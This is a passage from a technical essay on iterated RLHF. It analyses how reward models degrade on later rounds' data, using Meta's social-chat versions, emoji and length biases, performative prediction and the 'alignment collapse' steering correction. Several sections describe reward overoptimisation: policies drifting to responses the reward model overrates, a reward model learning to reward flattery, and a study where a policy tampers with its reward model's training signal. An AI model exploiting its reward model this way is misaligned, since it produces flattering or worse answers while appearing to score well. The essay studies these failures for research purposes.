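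Suppose raters prefer an answer they accept as correct to one they reject, and otherwise choose at random. If they accept 75% of correct answers and 46.7% of wrong ones, a correct answer beats a wrong one 64% of the time. If they instead accept 70.2% of wrong answers, as they did after training with the general reward model, the correct answer wins only 52% of the time. An estimate of P(l | s, q) from the first round would therefore be wrong in the second, even with the same raters and a perfect measure of correctness.

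## How reward models perform on the next round's data

Testing a reward model on comparisons collected after its training measures the combined effect of changes in responses, prompts and raters. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that text from a very different policy would be a large shift for a reward model trained on the original policy's text. Developers have published few such tests. Lambert observes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented", although many technical reports describe collecting it. Nie and colleagues provide the fullest public record, giving the accuracy of four successive reward models on four successive batches.

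### Fifteen versions of a social chat model

Meta's model plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It started from Llama 3.1 70B. Meta developed versions V1 to V7 before the public launch in July 2024 and released V8 to V15 by March 2025. The goal was engaging conversation, so "quality" here refers more to how engaging a response is than to whether it is correct.

Annotators compared responses in two settings. In static annotation, they read a finished conversation from internal or public use and judged the final response. In interactive annotation, they chatted with the character and judged each turn. The responses came from a pool of policies or from a model prompted to rewrite a response, so a batch is not a sample from one policy.

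Meta also ran a one-week A/B test of each public version, usually giving 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one. The tests measured engagement breadth, which is how regularly the average user engages during the week, and engagement depth, which is how much people engage among those who engage at all. The results show whether a version that the reward model scores higher also does better with users. In most RLHF papers, researchers cannot check this.

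### Accuracy on earlier and later batches

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. Each model trained on all data up to the month shown, and italics mark batches collected after that.

| Conversations | Model trained up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
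| Static | September 2024 | 72.5 | *57.2* | *55.8* | *57.5* |
| Static | October | 71.5 | 72.1 | *55.7* | *55.5* |
| Static | November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | *61.9* |
| Static | December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |
| Interactive | September 2024 | 60.8 | *50.3* | *50.0* | *51.3* |
| Interactive | October | 63.4 | 64.4 | *51.0* | *52.1* |
| Interactive | November | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | *54.6* |
| Interactive | December | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

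On static conversations, a reward model's accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower on the next batch than on its own latest batch. On interactive conversations, the September and October models did little better than guessing on later batches. Adding a new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch and hardly affected accuracy on the old ones.

Nie and colleagues also report accuracy on all the static data pooled, which rose from 65.2% for the September model to 74.6% for the December model. Most of this gain arises because the December model had trained on every batch in the pool, though they see it as evidence that the data from successive rounds accumulate well. On the September batch, which both models had trained on, accuracy improved by only 1.7 points.

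The paper does not say whether Meta kept the test pairs out of the training data, though it does say that Meta kept out the conversations used to evaluate the chat models. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. If Meta trained its reward models on the test pairs, the figures for old batches partly reflect memorisation. The italicised figures do not have this problem, because Meta collected the later batches after training those models.

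Two patterns make memorisation a serious possibility. The September model did no worse on the December batch than on the October one, whereas gradual drift should make later batches harder. Each model's performance also drops on data collected immediately after its cut-off date, as it would with memorisation, although the same drop could occur if every batch was distinctive.

In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair. On separate evaluation data, reward models that score one response at a time agreed with a randomly chosen annotator on 59% to 60% of pairs. When all three annotators agreed, the models matched their verdict on about 71% of pairs. The 72% to 75% on static batches would therefore be surprisingly high for held-out pairs with single labels, but normal for pairs on which annotators agreed. The paper does not specify which kind of label the batches contain.

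### Missing coverage or contradictory labels

If the test pairs were held out, the drop on new batches could mean that raters had reversed some of their preferences, or that the new pairs differed in ways the old data did not cover. These explanations predict different results for a model trained on both the old and new data.

Suppose half of September's pairs depend on emoji, and a reward model gets 80% of these right and 65% of the others. In one scenario, raters turn against emoji in October as strongly as they had favoured them. In the other, raters keep their preferences, but half of October's pairs depend on something new, such as a picture the character offers to draw. The September model does no better than chance on those pairs, while a model trained on October's data gets 80% of them right.

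| | September model on September | September model on October | Model trained on both, on September | Model trained on both, on October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters reverse their view of emoji | 72.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| October's pairs depend on something new | 72.5% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Meta's static data | 72.5% | 57.2% | 71.5% | 72.1% |

I chose the rates to match the first column, but the pattern across the other columns does not depend on the exact rates. If the new labels contradicted the old ones, a rule fitted to both would be less accurate on the old batch. Meta's figures look more like the result of missing coverage. Of the four conditions for carrying a fit from one round to the next, overlap therefore seems the most likely to have failed. Model flexibility seems less of a problem, since the December model fitted all four batches about equally well.

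However, a large reward model may be able to tell from the text which period a pair comes from, and could then learn opposite rules for September and October without losing accuracy on either. Memorising the pairs would have the same effect. The figures are therefore evidence against a widespread reversal of preferences, but they do not show that raters' standards stayed the same.

They also cannot isolate the effect of the policy. Each batch is dated exactly one week before the release of a new version, from V10 to V13, so the responses probably came from different policies. The prompts also changed, because Meta kept drawing new ones from recent traffic, though it limited some of this variation, for example by capping each character at 3% of conversations. The model's features changed too. V9 introduced pictures on request, and V10 allowed the model to offer them unprompted.

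Nie and colleagues attribute the batches' compatibility to nearly constant annotation guidelines. But the questions for annotators changed over time, and Meta adjusted the guidelines on emoji after releasing V12 in late November. If that adjustment affected the December batch, it did not visibly hurt performance. The November model scored 61.9% on that batch, the best result on any unseen batch.

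### Harder pairs in other projects

Accuracy can also fall on a new policy's responses because the pairs are harder to judge. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often human labellers agreed with one another on the same kinds of pairs, which helps check for this. Both summaries in each pair came from the same policy. The reward model had trained on summaries from smaller reinforcement-learning policies, but not on any from the final policy in the last row.

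| Policy that wrote both summaries | Reward model agrees with labeller | Labellers agree with one another | Labellers choose the longer summary | Labellers choose the one that copies more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 70.8% | 68.6% | 54.4% | 58.0% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 69.7% | 70.8% | 56.9% | 56.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 6.7 billion | 62.3% | 60.4% | 55.8% | 52.7% |

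The reward model's accuracy was 8.5 and 7.4 points lower on the final policy's summaries than on those from the two supervised policies, and agreement between labellers was 8.2 and 10.4 points lower. All or nearly all of the drop in accuracy could therefore be due to the pairs being harder to judge, although the figure for labeller agreement on the final policy's summaries has a standard error of about six points.

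The last two columns show how style relates to human labels in within-version pairs from different policies, which is rarely measured. The longer summary's advantage hardly changed, while the advantage of copying from the original post shrank. A change in raters probably doesn't explain this, because most batches included comparisons between the same two sources, and labellers' preference between them stayed constant within noise. But without a measure of quality, these figures cannot show whether labellers found copying less appealing or copying just stopped going along with better summaries.

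In another experiment, Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies much harder against an earlier reward model. As optimisation increased, summary quality first improved and then declined, and the reward model's predictions eventually correlated negatively with human preferences. Pairs that are harder to judge can reduce accuracy to chance but cannot make the correlation negative, so here the reward model itself was wrong about the new summaries.

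Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on three sets of comparisons. It was right on 74% of pairs from the initial models, 70% of pairs from rejection sampling and 67% of pairs from the RLHF policies. The model had trained on all three kinds of data, so these figures do not measure performance on an unseen round. The researchers attribute the decline to better responses being harder to tell apart. The smaller amount of data from the RLHF policies may also have contributed. Meta's December model shows no such decline across batches. If the test pairs were held out, harder pairs are a poor explanation for the failures on Meta's new batches.

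Reward models can also be too confident about unfamiliar responses. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that accuracy fell under distribution shift. It also measured calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, raters choose a response about 70% of the time when the model predicts 70%. Unfamiliar prompts had little effect on calibration. Calibration was excellent for responses far from the training data but poor for unfamiliar responses closer to it, where the models were overconfident. The next round's responses are probably also close to the training data, since one training run usually changes a policy only moderately.

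Some warning signs do not require new labels, but they are harder to interpret. *MetaRM* (2024) found that differences in reward between responses to the same prompt became less variable as reinforcement learning progressed, and concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to tell the responses apart. But training also makes a policy's responses more alike, which would narrow the differences even if the reward model were perfect.

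Replacing the raters with a large reward model makes new labels cheap, but that model may also be unreliable on later policies' responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses such a model, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes on human-written stories. The paper cautions that agreement with those votes does not establish that the model's preferences are reliable on later policies' responses.

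### High win rates and the failure of V12

Before releasing a version, Meta calculated how often a reward model scored that version's responses higher than the previous version's. The table compares these win rates with the A/B results and with the share of responses containing emoji.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Responses with emoji |
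|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% | 22.7% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% | 10.3% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% | 20.2% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% | 15.9% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% | 16.7% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% | not given |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% | not given |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% | not given |

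V12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, but breadth did not improve and depth fell. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. The accuracy figures support this. Meta's November reward model, from a week before V12's release, was right on only 62% of static pairs and 55% of interactive pairs in the next batch.

The researchers recommend keeping win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and watching for a gap between win rates on user and internal traffic. They write that V13 to V15 stayed within these limits, but V14's win rate on user traffic was 68.1%. V11 also exceeded 65%, and both V11 and V14 were clear successes. Apart from V12, versions with higher win rates on user traffic generally had larger gains in breadth. The gap is a more promising warning sign because it was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for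 any other version, but a rule based on one failure may not generalise.

The role of emoji in this failure is uncertain. The paper's text describes a sharp increase in emoji in V11 and V12, which Meta later reversed by adjusting guidelines and data. But in the figures above, both versions used emoji less often than V10 or V8. The text and the detailed figures are also inconsistent about false refusals by V15, so they may come from different evaluation sets. Even if the increase was real, emoji use alone does not explain the failure, because engagement rose substantially in V11 but not in V12.

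The relation between a stylistic feature, such as length, and quality can reverse across versions. From V2 to V8, the average response grew from 53 to 68 tokens, while the share of responses that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. From V8 to V14, the average fell to 41 tokens while engagement mostly rose. The longer response would therefore tend to come from the better version when V2 is compared with V8, but from the worse version when V8 is compared with V14.

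### Emoji that the reward model could not see

Nie and colleagues also tested whether the reward model caused the excessive emoji. They removed every emoji from the text the reward model scored, then trained the policy for 120 steps. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

The reward model cannot have rewarded the emoji directly. The researchers attribute the increase to the conversation history, because language models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns. This explains why responses contain emoji, but not why the number grew during the run, because Meta's training uses fixed histories.

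Emoji probably correlated with some rewarded feature, such as an enthusiastic tone or a close match with the mood of the conversation. In the earlier two-feature model, mean style rises even when its own reward weight is zero, if it correlates with a rewarded feature. Repeating the test with emoji also removed from the histories would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

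The history still matters for the causal graph. A graph with a single node for the prompt combines the user's latest message with responses that earlier policies wrote. Giving the history its own node reveals another path between rounds:

style of V11's responses → histories in V11's traffic → prompts for training V12 → style of V12's responses.

This path bypasses both the labels and the reward model, so correcting either one would not block it. Meta therefore also built a tool that removes overused phrases such as "OMG" and repairs broken formatting in both the reinforcement learning prompts and the fine-tuning examples. Repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%, although this does not show how much of the drop came from cleaning the prompts.

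Both responses in a comparison share the same conversation history, so the history does not favour either one by itself, but it can change how much raters like a style. For example, raters may like emoji in a playful conversation but find them out of place in a serious one. The average effect of emoji estimated from one round's histories may therefore not hold for the histories in the next round.

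An A/B test at Meta suggests that the conversation histories in prompts make a practical difference. Meta trained the same checkpoint on prompts from either the latest model's traffic or earlier versions' traffic. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Users may also have written different things in the two sets of prompts, so the gain does not isolate the effect of the model responses in those histories.

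Bai and colleagues found that their reward model overestimated how much crowdworkers would prefer later snapshots of a policy. During training, the reward model scored single responses added to conversations that other models had written, but in the crowdworkers' tests, the snapshots being compared wrote the whole conversation. When the researchers scored those conversations with the reward model instead, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. The reward model and the snapshots were the same in both cases, so much of the apparent error came from the difference in conversations.

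Ratings of single responses are more prone to this problem than comparisons. Meta trained models to predict when users would give a thumbs-up, and found that users often did so at the end of a conversation, when responses tend to contain thanks and flattery. The stage of the conversation influences both the flattery and the ratings, so a model trained on these ratings can learn to reward flattery even though it did not cause them. After V12, Meta used such predictions only to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

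### Tracking and filtering style

Meta monitors a changing list of surface features, including length, formatting, emoji and stock phrases such as "I feel like". For each feature, it compares chosen with rejected responses in the preference data, and accepted with rejected candidates in rejection sampling. It also measures the policy's responses after each stage of training, which helps identify the stage where a style spread.

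Differences between chosen and rejected responses can be a warning sign of what a reward model might learn, but they don't cleanly measure raters' taste because the responses may also differ in quality. Nie and colleagues do not publish the differences they found, so outsiders cannot check how those differences changed between rounds.

Meta's filter on pairs addresses the problem earlier, by limiting how much two responses may differ in length or number of emoji. Because it selects on the responses and not on the labels, it leaves the label mechanism unchanged for the remaining pairs. But it reduces coverage. If the filter removes every pair with a large difference, the reward model has to extrapolate when a later policy starts using many emoji.

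## Whether retraining corrects or reinforces a style error

Collecting comparisons in rounds may correct style errors by itself. When a policy begins to use far more emoji than its reward model's training data contained, the next round's comparisons include those responses, and raters can vote against them. But each new reward model learns from responses that the previous one helped to produce. If the previous model's mistakes are hard to detect from those responses, retraining may preserve or even enlarge them.

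A style error here is a difference between the weight a reward model gives a style and the weight raters give it. Raters can be wrong too, for example by preferring headings that don't improve an answer. New labels from the same raters can reveal a style error, but not mistakes in the raters' own preferences.

### How overuse can expose an error

Suppose raters don't care about headings, but the reward model adds 0.3 to the score of any response that has them. For two responses that differ only in headings, it predicts that 57% of raters will choose the one with headings, when only 50% do. Training on such pairs lowers the 0.3 bonus until the model predicts 50%.

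If a share p of the policy's responses have headings, regardless of the prompt, then in 2p(1 − p) of within-version pairs only one response has them. Such pairs make up 18% of the total when p is 10%, 50% when p is 50%, and about 10% when p is 95%. Overuse of headings therefore exposes the error only while the policy still writes some responses without them.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that retraining corrects errors. It proves that maximising the reward also produces hard examples for the current reward model. Retraining on these examples approximates a minimax game, in which policy training moves towards responses that the reward model gets wrong and reward-model training reduces the error on them. The proof assumes that policy training exposes errors that more data could fix, that the reward model's loss is sensitive to those errors, and that the KL penalty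 does not dominate. A policy that puts headings in every response would violate the second assumption, because the reward model's weight on headings would then have no effect on any predicted preference.

### A simulated labeller over four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the learned reward models had 70 million. In each of four iterations, they sampled responses to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, trained a new reward model on the labels, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Because the large model also served as the measure of true reward, they could track the gap between learned and true reward throughout.

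The gap narrowed over the iterations when the reward model was trained on all the data collected so far and the policy restarted each time from the original fine-tuned model. In the first iteration, true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive beyond that point. Gains were small after the third iteration, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

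Within each iteration, the learned and true rewards became more similar as the policy moved towards the kind of responses in the training data, then diverged as it moved past them. Retraining seems to correct the reward model's errors on responses similar to those in its training data, but leave errors on responses that are less similar.

Pooling all the data worked best, but it also gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons, against 1,000 for a model trained only on the latest round. To separate these effects, Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from all rounds. These did only slightly better than the latest-only models, so most of the advantage of pooling came with the larger amount of data. Retraining also helped without additional data, since the latest-only reward model had no more comparisons than the first one and still prevented the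 collapse in true reward. The study did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would show how much of the pooled result requires several rounds.

The labeller never changed, so label drift can't explain the result. The experiment also excludes rater error because it treats the large model's labels as correct. If that model rates long answers higher, they count as truly better. The experiment is good evidence that retraining can bring a reward model closer to its labeller. It doesn't measure style, so we don't know whether the policies dropped any particular habit.

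Without the restart, each policy continued from the previous one, and average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth iterations. The researchers attribute this to the policy's output becoming less random after prolonged training.

### Pooling can prevent overcorrection

Mixing rounds can matter more when the reward model is too simple to represent the raters' rule. Take the raters from the earlier example who like responses of 300 tokens best. The original policy averages 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50. The developer uses within-version pairs to fit a reward with a single coefficient for length, then applies ideal KL-penalised training with a KL weight of 0.1, restarting from the original policy each time.

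The fitted coefficient is (300 − average length in the data)/20,000 per token. Training shifts the mean by this coefficient times the variance, divided by the KL weight, so

new average length = 200 + 1.25 · (300 − average length in the data).

| Average length in tokens after | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient, latest data only | 325 | 169 | 364 | 120 |
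| One coefficient, pooled data | 325 | 247 | 253 | 255 |
| Reward that also includes squared length | 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 |

When each reward model is fitted only to the latest data, its slope has the right sign for the policy that supplied the data, but the policy's length swings more and more widely. Each correction overshoots because the fitted slope holds only near the lengths in that round. Pooling data across rounds averages the slopes and damps the swings. These fits assume unlimited labels, so the amount of data doesn't affect the results. A reward with a squared term represents the raters' curve exactly and needs no second round, though the KL penalty keeps the policy's average length below 300. Meta used all earlier batches for Llama 3's reward models, which may have had a similar damping effect.

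### Retraining until nothing changes

The general theory of such loops comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*. They write retraining as

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_t),

where θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. The average of 256 tokens in the table corresponds to such a point. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss on the data that it brings about itself.

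Retraining can settle on a model that doesn't have the lowest possible error, as a coin example from the paper shows. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts a chance of heads of 0.5 + θX, and the real chance is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining moves θ to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and it settles at 0.25, where the average squared error is 0.188. At θ = 0.33 the error would be 0.183, because more extreme predictions make the coin more predictable. Likewise, in RLHF, a stable reward model fits raters' choices among responses from the policy trained on it, but another reward model might lead to a better policy.

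Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data responds weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to the curvature and smoothness of the loss. If the response is stronger, retraining can go back and forth forever, as in the first row of the table. RLHF isn't generally guaranteed to meet the condition for convergence, because a slightly different reward can produce a very different policy.

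### Hardt's stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses what happens when a model's influence on its data is strong. Let h be the model in use. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for features X is αf*(X) + βh(X). The stable signal f* does not depend on the model, α is its strength, and β measures how far outcomes follow the model's predictions (it has nothing to do with the KL weight). Retraining by least squares, with a penalty δ on large predictions, then gives

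f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t)/(1 + δ).

Suppose the stable signal αf* is 1 for a plain, correct response and 0 for a wrong one full of emoji, but the first reward model scores them 0 and 3.

| Feedback and penalty | Response | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, δ = 0 | Plain, correct | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| β = 0.5, δ = 0 | Emoji, wrong | 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0 |
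| β = 1.2, δ = 0 | Plain, correct | 0 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 3.64 | grows without limit |
| β = 1.2, δ = 0 | Emoji, wrong | 3 | 3.60 | 4.32 | 5.18 | grows without limit |
| β = 1.2, δ = 0.5 | Plain, correct | 0 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.63 | 3.33 |
| β = 1.2, δ = 0.5 | Emoji, wrong | 3 | 2.40 | 1.92 | 1.54 | 0 |

With β at 0.5, the original error halves at each step, and the correct response overtakes the other at the second step. With β at 1.2, the scores grow without bound, but a penalty of 0.5 restores convergence even though the model's influence is still stronger than the signal. In general, the scores converge if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the limit is αf*/(1 + δ − β). This limit distorts the scale of the stable signal but preserves its ranking. For binary labels, Hardt derives the same recursion without the penalty, using log-odds instead of averages.

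The formula does not depend on how often each kind of response appears, which is what a new policy changes. The average loss is a sum over feature values, with each term weighted by that value's frequency. A fully flexible model can choose its prediction for each value separately, and multiplying a term by a positive weight does not move its minimum. If raters choose one response over another 60% of the time, the best prediction for that pair is 60% whether such pairs make up 1% of the data or half of it. The argument fails if a frequency drops to zero, so it requires overlap, which Hardt calls common support. It also fails if the model has to compromise between feature values, as the model with a single length coefficient did.

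With fixed raters, β is zero. A fully flexible reward model with common support and unlimited labels would then be correct after one round, and further rounds could not improve it. The gains that Wolf and colleagues measured must therefore come from departures from these conditions, such as small reward models, 1,000 labels per round, and responses that the first policy almost never produced.

The features must also include quality. Otherwise a change of policy like developer A's looks like feedback from the raters.

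### What feedback could mean for raters

Hardt applies the result to systems such as video recommendation and language models trained partly on their own text, so extending it to RLHF is an interpretation. In this reading, f is the reward model's score difference for a pair, αf* is the raters' lasting preference, and β is how far labels move towards whatever the current reward model favours. β would be positive if raters come to expect the policy's usual style and negative if they tire of it. Revising the guidelines after a surge in emoji would also be negative feedback. If β is moderately negative, scores alternate above and below their limit as they converge to it.

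Read this way, the result supports correction, with two reservations. First, retraining recovers what raters stably prefer, including any lasting taste for headings. Second, the ranking is guaranteed to be right only if β is the same for all responses. Hardt also treats feedback that varies with the features, where the limit without a penalty is s(x)/(1 − β(x)) and s is the stable part of the outcome. Suppose a correct response has s = 1 and no feedback, while an emoji-filled one has s = 0.6 and β = 0.5 because raters get used to emoji. Their scores converge to 1 and 1.2, so retraining ends up ranking the emoji-filled response above the correct one.

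If the reward model supplies its own labels, there is no stable signal. With αf* = 0, β = 1 and no penalty, the recursion returns the old scores unchanged. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports an experiment close to this case, in which repeatedly retraining a reward model's output layer on labels derived from the original reward model improved only slightly on ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the small gain mainly to the source of the labels.

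When new labels come partly from raters and partly from the reward model, keeping early labels that contain an error slows its removal. Hardt analyses language models that train on a mixture of real and model-made text, and the same arithmetic applies to labels if every batch covers the same kinds of pairs. Suppose half of each round's labels come from raters and half from the current reward model. Training on only the latest round halves the remaining error each time, leaving 6% of the original error after four rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the labels, and each round adds as many as the initial batch had, 49% remains. Keeping old data helped in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, but no label there was ever wrong by the study's own measure.

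### How a policy steers its next reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ordinary repeated RLHF leaves something out. Policy training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's responses will help determine the next one. If training took this into account, they show, it would maximise

r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩, with I(x, y) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x, y).

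The first term is the usual reward. In the steering term, I is the influence of a response, meaning how the reward model's parameters would shift if that response had slightly more weight in its training data. This influence depends on the gradient of the response's loss, ∇ℓ, and the curvature of the total loss, H. The vector ḡ is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average reward fastest. The product is positive when writing more of this response now raises scores after retraining, and negative when it lowers them. The word "steering" doesn't imply that the policy intends this effect. For comparisons, the formula also averages over the other response in the pair.

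Because H is too expensive to compute for a large model, Gauthier and colleagues replace the term by a response's effect on its own score. With a squared-error loss this is

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where U is the true value and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily training can change the score. Suppose one response has a score of 8 but a true value of 5, another has a score of 7 and a true value of 7.5, and ‖∇r‖² is 4 for both. With a weight of 0.1 on the correction, the overrated response falls to 6.8 and the underrated one rises to 7.2, so the better response now ranks first.

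The approximation may be safer than the exact term. The exact term favours any response that raises later scores, even if it does so by misleading the reward model about other responses. For example, an excellent answer with headings might lead the reward model to give headings more credit everywhere. The approximation depends only on whether a response's own score is too high or too low.

Without the correction, training moves the policy towards responses the reward model overrates. New labels then reduce the error there, but by then the policy may have moved to another region with too few labels. Gauthier and colleagues call the failure to escape this cycle "alignment collapse".

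One case with an exact solution shows how an error can last forever. The reward is linear in a response's features, and the policy always gives the single response that maximises reward minus a penalty for large feature values. That response has its features in the same proportions as the reward weights. If the reward model initially weights style half as much as quality, every response has half as much style as quality. Feedback on these responses can scale both weights together but cannot change their ratio, and the process converges to a stable point that is worse than the best available response. The error is permanent only if the responses have no random variation, because such variation would allow retraining to separate the two weights.

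### Evidence for the steering correction

Gauthier and colleagues also simulated a policy that does vary. They used points in a ten-dimensional space instead of texts, and the reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent points. With two layers of 32 units, ordinary retraining stayed far from the best point, while training with the correction reached it. With two layers of 256 units, ordinary retraining largely avoided the collapse. Keeping the 500 most recent points did not reliably help the 32-unit network, but keeping the full history brought it close to the best point.

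The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, as the policy. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short candidates for a prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one with the highest score. The baseline scored candidates by reward alone. One variant added a correction based on the labeller's own preferences, and another estimated that correction from how the reward model's predictions had changed in its last update. Another language model then judged the resulting policies on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

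| Compared with ordinary retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the labeller's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from the last update | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The more practical variant, which doesn't consult the labeller when choosing a response, has the weaker result. Nearly half of its comparisons were ties, and counting each as half a win gives a win rate of 52.5%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 from a single training run. In the other variant, the labeller's preferences directly influence which response is chosen, an advantage the baseline doesn't have. Its larger gain may come as much from that extra information as from anticipating the next reward model.

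The labels are a more serious limitation. A frozen copy of the same Llama model produced them by selecting whichever response it could predict better word by word, without assessing truth or helpfulness. A correction based on such labels probably keeps the policy close to its starting point, which alone might preserve truthfulness. The paper can't rule this out because it compares the three trained policies only with one another, not with the starting model. The judge's instructions also penalised confident false statements, which favours caution, and in several of the published examples the policy with the labeller-based correction declines to answer.

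Finally, only the last layer of the reward model was trainable. The small-network results suggest that limited capacity makes collapse more likely, so this setup made collapse easier to find. The problem is probably smaller for a developer who retrains a whole reward model on human labels, though nobody has run that comparison.

### The assumptions that decide

The two sets of experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, larger reward models and a complete history helped, and Wolf and colleagues saw both failure and recovery, depending on whether the policy restarted. Restarting removes the errors the policy learned from the last reward model, so the new reward model only has to prevent them from recurring. A policy that continues from its last version has to unlearn those errors, which requires it to produce alternatives.

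Correcting a style error therefore depends on the data containing responses both with and without the style. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a policy whose better responses tended to contain the word "AI". In pairs with otherwise similar content, the language model that labelled the comparisons chose the response without the word 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its labels nevertheless scored the response with the word higher in 77% of such pairs, and after PPO or DPO practically every response contained it. Pairs drawn from a single version of the policy cannot reveal the mistake after that point, but older data or pairs drawn from different versions could. Hahm and colleagues report that repeated RLHF did not solve the problem without lowering response quality.

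A style can also spread when the labels and the reward are both accurate. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a relative of DPO in which the new policy is proportional to

reference policy · e^(strength × average win rate).

Suppose raters choose a response with headings over one without them 55% of the time, and the strength is 10. One round then adds 0.5 to the log-odds of using headings. If the reference never changes, a policy that began at 50% uses headings in 62% of responses, however many rounds follow. If the developer makes each new policy the next reference, the share rises to 62%, 73%, 82% and 88% over four rounds. Collecting more labels would not stop this, because raters would still prefer headings 55% of the time. The paper proves that this kind of repeated retraining can collapse onto a few responses, or oscillate when preferences are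 circular, and that limiting how far each round moves the policy and its reference can keep it stable.

Whether retraining corrects or reinforces a style error in a given project depends on whether the comparisons still contain the alternative style, whether the reward model can represent the raters' rule, whether the labels are independent of the reward model, and how far each round moves the policy. Developers rarely vary these factors one at a time. For example, Meta adjusted its guidelines and data while retraining its social chat model, so that case doesn't test whether retraining alone corrects a style error.

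## How to keep causal estimates valid across rounds

A developer with two rounds of comparisons can test whether the apparent style effect has changed by fitting one regression to both:

log-odds that the first response wins = β · Δs + γ · R · Δs.

Here Δs is the difference in style between the two responses, and R is 0 in the first round and 1 in the second. β is the apparent style effect in the first round, and the interaction γ is the change in that effect from the first round to the second. If Δs has variance 1, the style coefficient estimated from a round of n comparisons has a standard error of roughly 2/√n. With 10,000 comparisons per round, the standard error of γ is 0.028, so a fall from 0.20 to −0.14, as in the best-of-four example, would be easy to detect.

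A clear interaction with round means that the first round's coefficient would mislead in the second, but it doesn't explain why. Developer A's raters never changed, yet the coefficient on length went from +0.36 to −0.36. Grading the responses for correctness would help explain the change, because the length coefficient is zero in both rounds once the regression includes correctness and its interaction with round.

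An interaction near zero is only weak evidence that the estimates are correct. In the earlier example of ideal KL-penalised training with an initial correlation of 0.3, the interaction would be zero because the coefficient was 0.50 in both rounds, but the true effect was 0.2. The test can also give false alarms. In the table on near-ties, smaller quality differences alone raised the coefficient from 0.13 to 0.19. Two other false alarms can be avoided by giving cross-version pairs their own coefficient and by adding a squared term for length in case raters prefer medium lengths.

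### Relabelling the old policy's responses

The causal graph suggests a better test, which is to change the responses and the labels one at a time. The developer keeps a sample of within-version pairs from the old policy and has the new round's raters judge them again, mixed in with the new pairs so that nobody knows which are which. Both policies should answer the same prompts, with the same conversation histories. Invented coefficients show how this works:

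| Apparent style effect | Labels from the old round | Labels from the new round |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's responses | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| New policy's responses | not available | −0.14 |

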